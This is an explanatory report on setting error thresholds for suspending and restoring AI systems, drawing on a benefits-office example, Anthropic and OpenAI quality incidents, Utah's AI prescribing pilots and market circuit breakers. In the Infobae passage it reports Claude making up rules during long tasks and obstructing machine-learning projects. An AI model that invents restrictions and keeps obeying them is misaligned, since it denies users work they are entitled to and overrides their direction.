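The second bug sometimes made the models produce text that did not belong, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The third emerged in August 2025, when Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround they had added in December 2024 for a fault that occasionally dropped the most likely next word from consideration. They believed they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault. With this bug, the same request could succeed once and fail the next time, and the result could change when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

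Anthropic's standard tests did not pick up the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a model could make more of them and still finish the test tasks, and partly because the test results were too noisy. For example, suppose a model normally passes 80% of a 500-question test. Chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.8 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server and all of them failed, the score would fall by only 0.64 points.

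Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the investigation further. They restrict engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the bad answers. The three bugs also caused different symptoms on different platforms, and the complaints seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's traffic change.

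Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and planning to run them continuously on the systems that serve real users. It also promised better tools for investigating complaints while protecting users' privacy. Privacy is less of an obstacle to detecting errors at the benefits office, because its staff already handle the claims. But privacy could still slow a repair if the office is not allowed to send those claims to the provider.

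OpenAI had a similar experience with Codex, its programming agent. Users complained in the weeks around the launch of a new model in September 2025, although neither the company's main product statistics nor its employees' use of Codex showed a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team investigated by changing the feedback form so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it. The team also moved all employees to the same version that customers used, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

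The team found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Part of the decline came from changes in how people used Codex. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a summary and continues from there. This was happening in more sessions, and tests confirmed that results got worse with each summary in a session. A test made up of short tasks would not have detected this form of drift.

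OpenAI's statistics also showed faster responses, while users said that tasks were taking longer to finish. Both could be true, because OpenAI measured the speed of each response, and in some of the reported sessions the model kept retrying a task and waiting longer each time.

Anthropic had more trouble in the spring of 2026, after promising better tests. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a new round of complaints to three product changes. The company began investigating in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. The dates of all six faults and changes show how long each lasted:

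| Fault or change at Anthropic | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September (the fix took until 18 September to reach every platform) | 30 |
| Out-of-place characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Most likely word dropped (Claude Haiku 3.5) | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9–10 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
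| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic deliberately reduced the default amount of reasoning. Its tests had shown slightly worse results but much faster answers, and the company considered the change worthwhile until users objected. Better monitoring would not have settled the disagreement over how much loss of quality is acceptable.

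An ordinary bug deleted the reasoning. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it kept clearing it at every turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments, one of which suppressed the bug in most sessions, made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact version customers get.

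Weeks of testing had also found nothing wrong with the instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one of the tests only after it ran a broader set and removed the lines of the model's instructions one at a time. The company reversed the change and said it would run broad tests for every such change and release risky ones gradually. A gradual release helps monitoring because engineers can compare users who have the new version with users who do not, during the same week and on similar work.

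A provider can also make monitoring harder by keeping its changes secret. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (November 2026) described complaints that Claude was obstructing long machine-learning projects. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained it to sabotage work. He attributed some of the problems to excessive caution, in which Claude makes up rules during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic had found this in two of its models and was working on a fix.

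Anthropic acknowledged that, just after releasing Claude Fable 5 in June, it had secretly restricted some requests about language-model research to hinder competitors. It withdrew the restrictions after two days, and Arbus said that not telling users had been a mistake. A deployer whose error rate jumped during those two days would not have known about the restrictions, and could have spent weeks looking for a fault in its own data.

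## Where should the suspension threshold be set?

The best suspension threshold depends on how much harm comes from suspending a reliable system relative to running an unreliable one, so no single error rate suits every system. Even a carefully chosen threshold will often lead to the wrong decision if staff check only a few hundred outputs. Some harms are so rare that no realistic number of checks can show whether a system is below the threshold.

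### Two simple limits for the benefits tool

The benefits office accepts an error rate of 1% but not 2%, so it could put the limit halfway between them. Since 1.5% of 500 checked claims is 7.5, it would suspend the tool after any week with eight or more errors. Or it could wait for an audit in which more than 2% of the claims are wrong, which means 11 or more errors. Either limit will sometimes lead to the wrong decision by chance:

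| Limit | Chance of suspending the tool in a given week if its true error rate is 1% | Chance of not suspending it if its true error rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 errors | 13% | 22% |
| 11 errors | 1.3% | 58% |

With a limit of eight errors, the office would suspend a good tool about seven times a year. With a limit of 11, it would do so less than once a year on average, but a tool with a 2% error rate would pass more than half of its weekly audits. A contract that requires suspension when "more than 2%" of checked claims are wrong would let such a tool stay in use in most weeks, even though the wording seems to rule out a 2% error rate.

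Moving the limit reduces one risk and increases the other. To reduce both, the office has to check more claims. About 1,600 checks, or just over three weeks of audits, could bring both risks close to 5%. A CUSUM chart also combines evidence from several weeks, but someone still has to choose its alarm level.

The office also hasn't decided whether an error rate of 1.5% is acceptable. A tool with that rate would reach eight errors in just under half of all weeks, so whether it was suspended would depend on chance.

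### Comparing the costs of the two mistakes

The office can choose a limit more systematically by estimating what each mistake would cost. Let C be the loss from stopping an acceptable tool instead of running it, and D the loss from running an unacceptable tool instead of stopping it. Both cover the time until the next decision, which here is a week. If p is the probability that the tool is unacceptable, then:

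- suspending it loses (1 − p) × C on average, because suspension is a mistake only if the tool is acceptable
- continuing loses p × D on average

Suspension is the cheaper choice when p is greater than C/(C + D).

Suppose suspending a good tool for a week would cost $20,000 in overtime and delays, while running a bad one would cost claimants and the office $180,000. D is nine times C, so the limit is 10%. The office should then suspend the tool if the chance that it is bad is more than 10%, even if it is probably fine.

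If the office had no fallback and claimants went unpaid during a suspension, C might also be $180,000, and the limit would rise to 50%. An organisation that keeps a good fallback can therefore suspend its system earlier.

To use this rule, the office has to turn an audit result into a probability. Suppose it thinks, from experience, that in an ordinary week there is a 5% chance that the tool's error rate has risen to 2%. The audit then finds nine errors. Nine errors are about 3.5 times as likely at an error rate of 2% as at 1%, so the odds that the rate has risen increase from 1:19 to 3.5:19, a probability of about 16%. The office should suspend the tool. After eight errors the probability would be 8%, and the tool could stay in use.

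The number of errors needed depends heavily on the starting estimate:

| Estimated chance of a decline before the audit | Errors needed to justify suspension |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 9 |
| 20% | 7 |

A 20% chance might be realistic just after a major update, and a 1% chance in a quiet month. The same eight errors could therefore justify suspension in one week and not in another, which a fixed weekly limit does not allow for.

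One weakness is that someone has to estimate the costs and the starting probability. The provider loses revenue during a suspension and will probably argue for a high C. Wrong refusals mostly hurt claimants, who aren't party to the contract, so an office that counted only its own expenses would set D too low and suspend too late. The calculation also assumes that the error rate is either 1% or 2%. Even so, it makes the two sides argue about costs, which they would otherwise settle without noticing when they picked a percentage.

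### Which errors to count

A limit on the overall error rate treats all errors alike, regardless of how serious they are or whom they affect. The tool could get every foster parent's claim wrong and still stay below 2% overall. A separate 2% limit for each group would prevent this, but with only about five foster parents' claims in each audit, a single error would suspend the tool for them. The office therefore also has to specify how many of a group's claims staff must check before the limit applies.

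For AI agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose 12 metrics in four groups:

- consistency, or whether the agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task
- robustness, or whether it copes with technical faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its success
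- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general research and customer service tasks. Each model attempted each task five times. Reliability improved much less than accuracy over the period, and barely improved on the research tasks. The models often failed tasks they had completed on another attempt. Most handled technical faults well, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. The newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was more accurate.

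These results come from two sets of tasks, with one agent setup for each, so they don't predict how the benefits tool would behave. They do show that a provider cannot infer consistency from a good accuracy score.

Inconsistency matters to claimants because two people in identical circumstances can get different decisions. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, considers both accuracy and consistency necessary before a model can be used in a system whose failures could hurt people. But consistency alone is not enough. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four attempts out of five scores 0.36, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. A tool that refused every foster parent every time would therefore get a perfect consistency score for those claims,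 even if the refusals were wrong.

Severity is just as hard to reduce to one number. The safety score in the same work is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, as does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters, and they treat any decline in the safety metrics as a breach of a separate hard limit. The equal scores of these two agents are a reason to go further and set a limit on severe errors alone. The benefits office might tolerate many misspelt letters but very few refusals that leave someone unable to pay rent.

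The threshold should also depend on whether a person reviews the output. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that completes 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts on its own. A tool that decides claims needs a stricter threshold than one that drafts decisions for staff to approve.

### Perfection, human staff or the fallback

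Suspending a tool helps claimants only if its replacement makes fewer errors. If the office's staff get 3% of claims wrong, replacing a tool that gets 2% wrong would add 100 wrong decisions a week. If staff get 0.5% wrong, even a tool at the acceptable rate of 1% makes 50 more errors a week than they would. An office cannot tell which case applies unless it has audited its own staff.

The tool should be compared with the fallback as it would work during a suspension. Staff who normally handle a few hundred difficult claims would suddenly have 10,000 to decide, and would probably make more mistakes than usual. It also matters who the errors affect, because a tool's errors can all fall on foster parents, while the same number of staff errors might be spread across all sorts of claimants.

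Human performance can be a demanding standard. The engineer Steven Shladover calculates in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations More Urgently Than We Need Smarter* that US drivers have one fatal crash per 3.6 million hours of driving and one crash with injuries per 61,000 hours, approximately. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes a dilemma in demanding that much from the start. Cars that reach the roads before they are ready might match the average driver sooner and save more lives overall, but a crash could cause enough public anger to stop the industry.

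Utah has tried to make the human comparison explicit. The state lets companies test AI under temporary exemptions from some of its rules, including those on who may practise medicine. For medical pilots, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to publish how often human reviewers disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with one another. Without the second figure, readers could mistake the first for an error rate. If two doctors disagree about 6% of patients, an AI that disagrees with a doctor equally often is no further from medical opinion than another doctor would be.

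### When the mix of cases changes

A tool's error rate can cross the threshold even if the tool works as well as before. Suppose it gets 0.5% of simple claims wrong and 5% of complex ones:

| Situation | Errors on simple claims | Errors on complex claims | Share of claims that are complex | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 0.5% | 5% | 10% | 0.95% |
| More complex claims arrive | 0.5% | 5% | 30% | 1.85% |
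| The tool gets worse, but the usual mix returns | 0.7% | 7% | 10% | 1.33% |

An influx of complex claims pushes the tool's error rate above the 1.5% limit, although the tool hasn't changed. When the usual mix of claims returns, the rate falls back below the limit, even though the tool has since become worse at both complex and simpler claims.

To see whether the tool has changed, the office can calculate what the error rate would have been with a fixed mix of claims, such as 10% complex. This adjusted rate is 0.95% in the first two situations and 1.33% in the last. But 185 people a week still get wrong decisions during the influx. The adjusted rate is better for deciding whether the provider has something to repair, and the actual rate is better for deciding whether the tool should keep handling these claims. The office might give only the complex claims to staff, if staff get fewer than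 5% of them wrong.

A change Utah made to one of its agreements addresses part of this problem. Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that a doctor originally wrote, and doctors at first review every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. The pilot was originally due to become eligible for lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 of its own, and the state must still approve the move to lighter supervision. Easy renewals in one group therefore no longer count toward lighter supervision for a riskier group.

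### When reviewers disagree about the right answer

Every error rate depends on someone's judgement of what counts as an error. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports five months of results from Doctronic. The AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered 31% of these referrals too cautious.

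The agreement rate is 91% if only the recommended renewals count, but about 85% if unnecessary referrals also count as disagreements. Neither figure would meet a 95% limit. Yet the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents in roughly the first three months, and Doctronic rated the disagreements it analysed as having at most minor-to-moderate risk, so a limit on serious harm would have let the pilot continue.

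Agreement can also overstate how well the AI works. The doctors judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, they might have agreed with a renewal they would otherwise have refused.

Auditors' mistakes can easily trigger a false alarm. Suppose the benefits tool has a true error rate of 1%, and auditors wrongly mark 1% of its correct decisions as errors. The measured rate will be almost 2%, and the office may suspend a good tool. Rabanser and colleagues had a similar problem in their customer service tests, where other researchers had found faults in 24 of the 50 tasks. When Rabanser's team removed those tasks, the models' accuracy rose significantly. The models' stated confidence also looked more accurate, because confident, correct answers had been marked wrong under the faulty answer keys.

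A second auditor could review each suspected error, which would usually mean five to ten extra checks a week. But this could only lower the error count. To find errors that the first auditor missed, the second would also have to review some of the claims that passed.

### The rule of three for rare harms

By the rule of three, staff who check n outputs and find no errors can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/n. At an error rate of p, the probability of n correct outputs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n when n is large. A week's audit of 500 claims with no errors would therefore show only that the rate is probably below 0.6%.

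Much rarer errors can still matter. Suppose the tool sometimes prints a claimant's new address on a letter to a violent former partner, and the office can tolerate this in at most one claim in 100,000. To be confident that the tool meets this limit, the office would need to check 300,000 claims without finding such a letter, which would take more than 11 years at 500 a week.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the US caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were at least that safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars travelling day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2016.

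The 275 million miles assumes no deaths, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would need about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet, to estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to compare injury rates.

The calculation also assumes that the system and its use stay the same throughout the test. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who notes this assumption but considers the conclusion right. A company would update its software many times in 12.5 years. Strictly, each significant update would restart the count, unless the company had other evidence that the new version was at least as safe.

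An organisation therefore cannot wait for the measured rate of rare disasters to cross a threshold. It can stop the system after a single severe event, or set limits on more frequent warning signs. Shladover, for example, would require companies to report near misses, abrupt manoeuvres and occasions when a person takes control, as well as crashes. The benefits office could count letters the tool misaddressed but staff caught before posting.

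### Utah's acne-prescribing pilot

Utah's pilot with Nolla Health combines an agreement rate, a ban on certain errors and gradually lighter supervision. Since 5 October 2026, Nolla's app has assessed photographs of patients' faces and their medical histories, and chosen among eight acne medicines that patients apply to the skin. The patient numbers come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026):

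| Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Before each prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 400 | After the app has sent the prescription, once a week |
| After the first 500 | A sample of at least 10% each month |

To move to the next phase, the app must agree with the reviewing doctors in at least 95% of cases and miss no "hard stops", according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that should make the app block the prescription or refer the patient to a doctor.

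One hundred patients is a small sample for a 95% limit. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that Nolla's system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests. A system with a true rate of 96% has about a 21% chance of scoring below 95% in its first 100 cases, while one with a true rate of 93% has about a 29% chance of passing. A result of 95 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 90%.

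The evidence about hard stops could be weaker still. If the app misses no hard stops among 100 patients, then by the rule of three it misses them in fewer than about 3% of patients. After 500 patients with no misses, the limit is 0.6%. But only some patients have a condition that should stop the app. If ten of the first 100 do and the app catches all ten, it could still be missing about a quarter of such cases. The state would learn more by also testing the app on invented patients who all have such conditions.

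The limits are still defensible for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set stricter ones for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. Legion needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. A wrongly renewed antidepressant can do more harm than an unsuitable cream, so Utah was right to ask for more evidence.

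The 95% figure determines when supervision can become lighter, but a single event can make it stricter again. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a company in a pilot of this kind must report a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every case. In the application form in its *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the office also asks companies how they would return to an earlier phase if their performance measures got worse. Monthly samples could detect a gradual decline only slowly. If the app writes 200 prescriptions a month and gets two wrong, a 10% sample has only about a 19% chance of including at least one of the errors.

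### Error budgets

Many software companies use error budgets, a method that Google's engineers popularised, instead of a single limit. A team decides how much failure it will accept over a period and tracks how much of that allowance it has used. For example, if an online service should be available 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. While some of the budget remains, the team can release new features. Once the team has used up the budget, it normally stops releasing features and works on reliability, but the service keeps running.

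The benefits office could set a budget of 85 errors per quarter. Staff check 6,500 claims in the quarter's 13 weeks, so the budget allows an error rate of about 1.3%. A tool with a 1% error rate would make about 65 errors in the checked claims and would exceed the budget in under 1% of quarters. A tool with a 2% error rate would use up the budget in about eight and a half weeks.

The office would suspend the tool when its error budget ran out, but it could respond earlier. If the tool used half its budget in the first five weeks, the office might refuse all updates except repairs and ask the provider for an explanation. A good tool would almost never use its budget that quickly, while a tool with a 2% error rate usually would. The office could also count a severe error as ten ordinary ones.

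Unlike a weekly limit, this does not suspend the tool after one unlucky week, and it lets the provider see a suspension coming and try to prevent it. But a budget detects a sudden decline more slowly than a CUSUM chart. If it resets each quarter, it also discards evidence of a decline that began just before the quarter ended, so the office should always use the most recent 13 weeks.

An error budget also suits a benefits office less well than a software company. Users of an online service accept some downtime in return for new features, but a claimant who loses a month's rent gains little from the tool's next update. The office should treat the budget as the most errors it will tolerate, and should not let the provider risk more errors on experiments just because the total is still below that limit. For severe harms, such as revealing someone's address to a violent former partner, the budget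 should be zero.

### Fixed numbers and expert judgement

Experts can recognise a danger before there is enough data to measure it. In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board sent the state a letter asking it to suspend the Doctronic AI prescription pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They argued that licensed practitioners should oversee prescription renewals and objected that the state had not consulted them. The board's chair, Alan Smith, feared that "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

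The state refused to stop the pilot because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That was a good reason not to stop it at once, but it did not show whether the AI would be safe without those reviews, and it was too early to tell from an error rate.

The board's objections may still have improved the programme. Some members had questioned particular medicines, and the state later removed two from the list, butalbital (used for headaches) and flecainide (used for abnormal heart rhythms). An average agreement rate across nearly 200 medicines would not have identified either one. Nolla met the board before its own pilot began, and a doctor chosen by the board now oversees its prescription reviews.

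Leaving suspension to judgement, without a numerical threshold, also has problems. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists performance measures such as agreement with doctors but sets no pass mark for them. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the state can ask for a plan to resolve the problem and end the agreement if it finds the plan inadequate. It can also end the agreement at any time for any reason. This lets the state respond to problems that nobody foresaw, but neither Doctronic nor patients can know in advance how much disagreement with doctors would lead the state to end the pilot. The agency that decides is responsible for both protecting the public and encouraging innovation, which could make it reluctant to stop a prominent pilot.

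A fixed numerical threshold is more predictable and harder to dispute after a bad result. However, it can be arbitrary, and companies may find ways to meet it without making the system more reliable. Shladover considers the data on automated driving insufficient for setting precise performance limits. He would instead require audited safety management and a safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that the company has dealt with the foreseeable hazards. Regulators would have to approve the safety case before the cars went into service.

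The office has enough data on the benefits tool's ordinary errors to set a numerical limit, and it should agree on that limit with the provider before the tool goes into use. Experts should be able to stop the tool earlier, for instance after one severe error or a change in the law that the tool does not yet reflect. They should not be able to keep it running past the limit simply because they expect next week's audit to be better. The temptation to do so will be strongest when the office has a backlog and too few staff, because a suspension would be most disruptive then.

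## How is a system suspended and brought back?

An organisation can respond to an unreliable system in steps, from a warning to a full suspension. It should usually choose the smallest step that keeps the errors from reaching people, because someone else has to do any work the system stops doing. A fixed threshold can trigger a suspension automatically, as on stock markets, but in four well-known AI cases people noticed the problem and decided what to do. The safest way to bring a system back is in stages, with more checking than before the suspension.

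### From a warning to a full stop

| Response | What the benefits office would do | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tell staff and claimants that the tool may count wages twice | The errors are minor and easy to spot |
| More human review | Have staff check every refusal before the letter goes out | Staff can recognise the errors but not predict them |
| Switching off one function | Give staff all claims from people who changed jobs | The errors affect a group that the office can identify |
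| Rollback | Return to last month's version | The errors arrived with an update |
| Limits on volume or place | Let the tool decide only 2,000 claims a week, or only those from one town | The cause is unknown and the office wants to limit the damage |
| Full stop | Send every claim to the fallback | The errors are severe or affect many kinds of claim |

Regulators can impose some of these steps too. They have restricted robotaxis, and under the EU's AI Act they can have a system disabled or recalled.

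A warning is the weakest response because it leaves other people to find the errors. Claimants warned that the tool may be wrong still can't see how it added up their wages.

Human review can also be weaker than it looks. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes radiologists who became worse at detecting disease because they relied too much on software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Reviewers at the benefits office should therefore decide each claim before they see the tool's answer, although this takes longer than approving a draft.

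A rollback is quick only if the old version still suits current conditions. If the income limit changed this month, last month's version will apply the old limit.

### Stock market circuit breakers

US stock exchanges halt trading when the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls by a set percentage from the previous day's close, so no one has to judge whether a halt is wise. A fall of 7% or 13% halts trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens at or after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

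The exchanges and their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), needed several attempts to arrive at these numbers. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) describes the changes:

| Year | Falls that halted trading | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, then equal to 12% and 19% | Share prices rose, so by 1996 the same falls were only 4.5% and 7% |
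| 1997 | 350 and 550 points | Both halts occurred on one day in October, after falls that the industry considered too small to justify them |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | In the "flash crash" of May 2010, prices fell 9% and rebounded without a halt |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% | Still in use |

A limit of 100 complaints a month for the benefits tool would have the same flaw as the 1988 limits, because it would become stricter as the number of claims grew.

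The current limits halted trading four times in March 2020. More than 9,000 shares and similar securities stopped trading promptly, but about 5,000 options trades still went through, and the markets had to cancel them. An order to suspend the benefits office's tool could likewise fail to reach a contractor who prints its letters.

The SEC concluded that the halts worked as designed and did not appear to harm the market, but it found the evidence inconclusive on whether they calmed prices. Three of the four came at the start of the trading day, when prices usually swing most, so the market might have become calmer anyway.

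Badly chosen limits may make things worse. In January 2016, China began halting stock trading for 15 minutes when share prices moved 5% and closing the market for the day when they moved 7%, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. Within a week, the market had closed early twice, the second time less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the mechanism that day, and a spokesman said it had done more harm than good. Analysts and investors quoted by Fortune (2016) thought the limits were too low and too close together.

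One possible reason is that traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it, which pushes prices towards the limit. Advisers to the SEC saw signs of this in China and suggested raising the first US limit to 10%, but the exchanges' study of March 2020 found no such effect in the United States. Users of an AI tool may respond to a limit similarly. For example, a manager who expects the benefits tool to be suspended by Friday could put as many claims as possible through it on Thursday.

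### Which decisions to automate

A share index is available every second, and nobody disputes the figure. The benefits tool's error rate takes days to measure because staff have to check claims, and the provider may disagree with their judgements. An automatic trigger works better with a figure the office can see at once, such as the number of refusals. If refusals jumped from 3,000 a week to 3,400, a program could hold the letters until someone had checked a sample. A false alarm would delay the letters by only a few hours, so the trigger could be fairly sensitive.

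A person should decide on longer suspensions, unless the tool has crossed a limit agreed in advance. Any staff member should be able to request a halt, and a named manager should have to answer within a day.

### What a full stop costs

Suppose the office's staff can decide 2,000 claims a week. If the office switches the tool off, 10,000 claims will still arrive each week, so the backlog will grow by 8,000 a week. After four weeks, 32,000 people will be waiting. At 2,000 decisions a week, someone who applies at the end of the fourth week will wait 16 weeks for a decision.

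If the tool's error rate is 2%, each week of suspension prevents 200 wrong decisions and leaves 8,000 more people waiting. This could be worthwhile if the tool is sending claimants' addresses to violent former partners. For ordinary errors, a smaller step will often do less harm, such as having staff take over one group of claims. They can do this without creating a backlog if the group makes up no more than a fifth of all claims.

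If most of the errors are wrong refusals, the office could let the tool's approvals stand and have staff decide the 3,000 claims a week that it would refuse. The backlog would then grow by 1,000 claims a week. The office could also pay claimants provisionally while they wait, which would shift some of the cost of the suspension from them to the public budget.

The estimate that staff can decide 2,000 claims a week may be too high. Stopping the tool doesn't correct the decisions it has already made, so someone has to review those too, and the people best able to do it are the ones deciding new claims.

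### Why the fallback needs practice

A fallback that nobody uses stops working. Experienced staff leave, those who remain forget the rules, and the older program still applies last year's income limit. If the office discovers this only when it needs to suspend the tool, it may keep the faulty tool running.

Staff stay in practice by deciding the 500 audited claims without seeing the tool's answers. The office can also run the older program on the same claims to find out how often that program is wrong.

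Neither exercise shows whether staff can handle 2,000 claims a week, so the office needs an occasional drill. Every year, the US exchanges and the most important trading firms test the messages used in a market halt. The benefits office could switch the tool off for one day. About 2,000 claims would arrive that day, and staff would decide about 400 of them. The other 1,600 claimants would wait a day longer, and the office would learn whether its estimate of what staff can handle was realistic.

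### Four AI systems that people stopped

| System | Who noticed | Time before the stop | What stopped | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis model at the University of Michigan | Nurses | 3–4 weeks after the first COVID-19 patient | Alerts to staff | The same model, then a new version |
| Apple's news summaries | News organisations and readers | About a month after the BBC's complaint | Summaries for news and entertainment apps | A revised version with warnings |
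| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | Some testers, then users | Three days after full release | The update | The previous version of the model |
| Starbucks's stock-counting tool | Shop staff | Nine months after its introduction | The whole tool | Counting by hand |

### Michigan's sepsis alerts

The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 on their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At Michigan, a score of 6 triggered an alert. In April 2020, nurses reported getting more alerts than they could handle, and the hospital's committee on clinical AI had the alerts switched off.

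Finlayson and colleagues, who include the committee's chair, Karandeep Singh, attribute this to a change in the patients. The model had learned a relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the pandemic altered it. This is concept drift, since the same symptoms now had a different likely explanation.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before the first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of patients fell by 35%, partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, but total alerts rose by 43%.

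The missing patients explain part of the increase. Even if none of them would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to about 14%. The remaining patients were also sicker on average, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy.

The hospital could still have been right to stop the alerts. Singh points out in Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number of alerts. A nurse who gets too many may start to ignore them, including the correct ones.

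Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model was triggering alerts at Michigan again before a second version replaced it. They do not explain what evidence led to its return. The hospital had adjusted the second version using records of its own past patients, and the study's data on that version begin in November 2024.

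The new version beat the old one on every measure at all four hospital systems in the study, but it still raised many false alarms. With the alert level set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% of the hospital stays it flagged at Michigan involved sepsis.

Ideally, the hospitals would have run both versions without showing staff the results before choosing one. This was not feasible because they depended on the models for patient care. Hospitals that can't pause a model's alerts for a test would presumably also struggle to suspend the model.

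### Apple's news summaries

In December 2024, an iPhone feature that used AI to shorten notifications showed some BBC readers a false summary saying that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing a health insurance executive, had shot himself. Willison (2024) wrote about the error on 14 December, along with a false summary of a New York Times headline. The feature also named the winner of the world darts championship hours before the competition began, according to SAN's *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines*.

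Apple first tried a milder response than suspension. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, it answered the BBC's complaint in January 2025 by promising to make clearer that AI had written the summaries. Critics considered this inadequate, and the feature got another headline wrong, this time from the Washington Post. On 16 January, Apple announced that it was disabling the summaries for news and entertainment apps while keeping them for other apps. Readers lost little because they could still read the publishers' own headlines.

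Apple may not have been able to see the errors itself because, as Willison understood it, the phones generated the summaries without sending the text elsewhere. But it could have run the same model on public headlines and paid people to check the results.

Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of a false headline. No test could prove that the risk is zero. Even after a million correct summaries in a row, the error rate could still be as high as about three in a million, by the rule of three.

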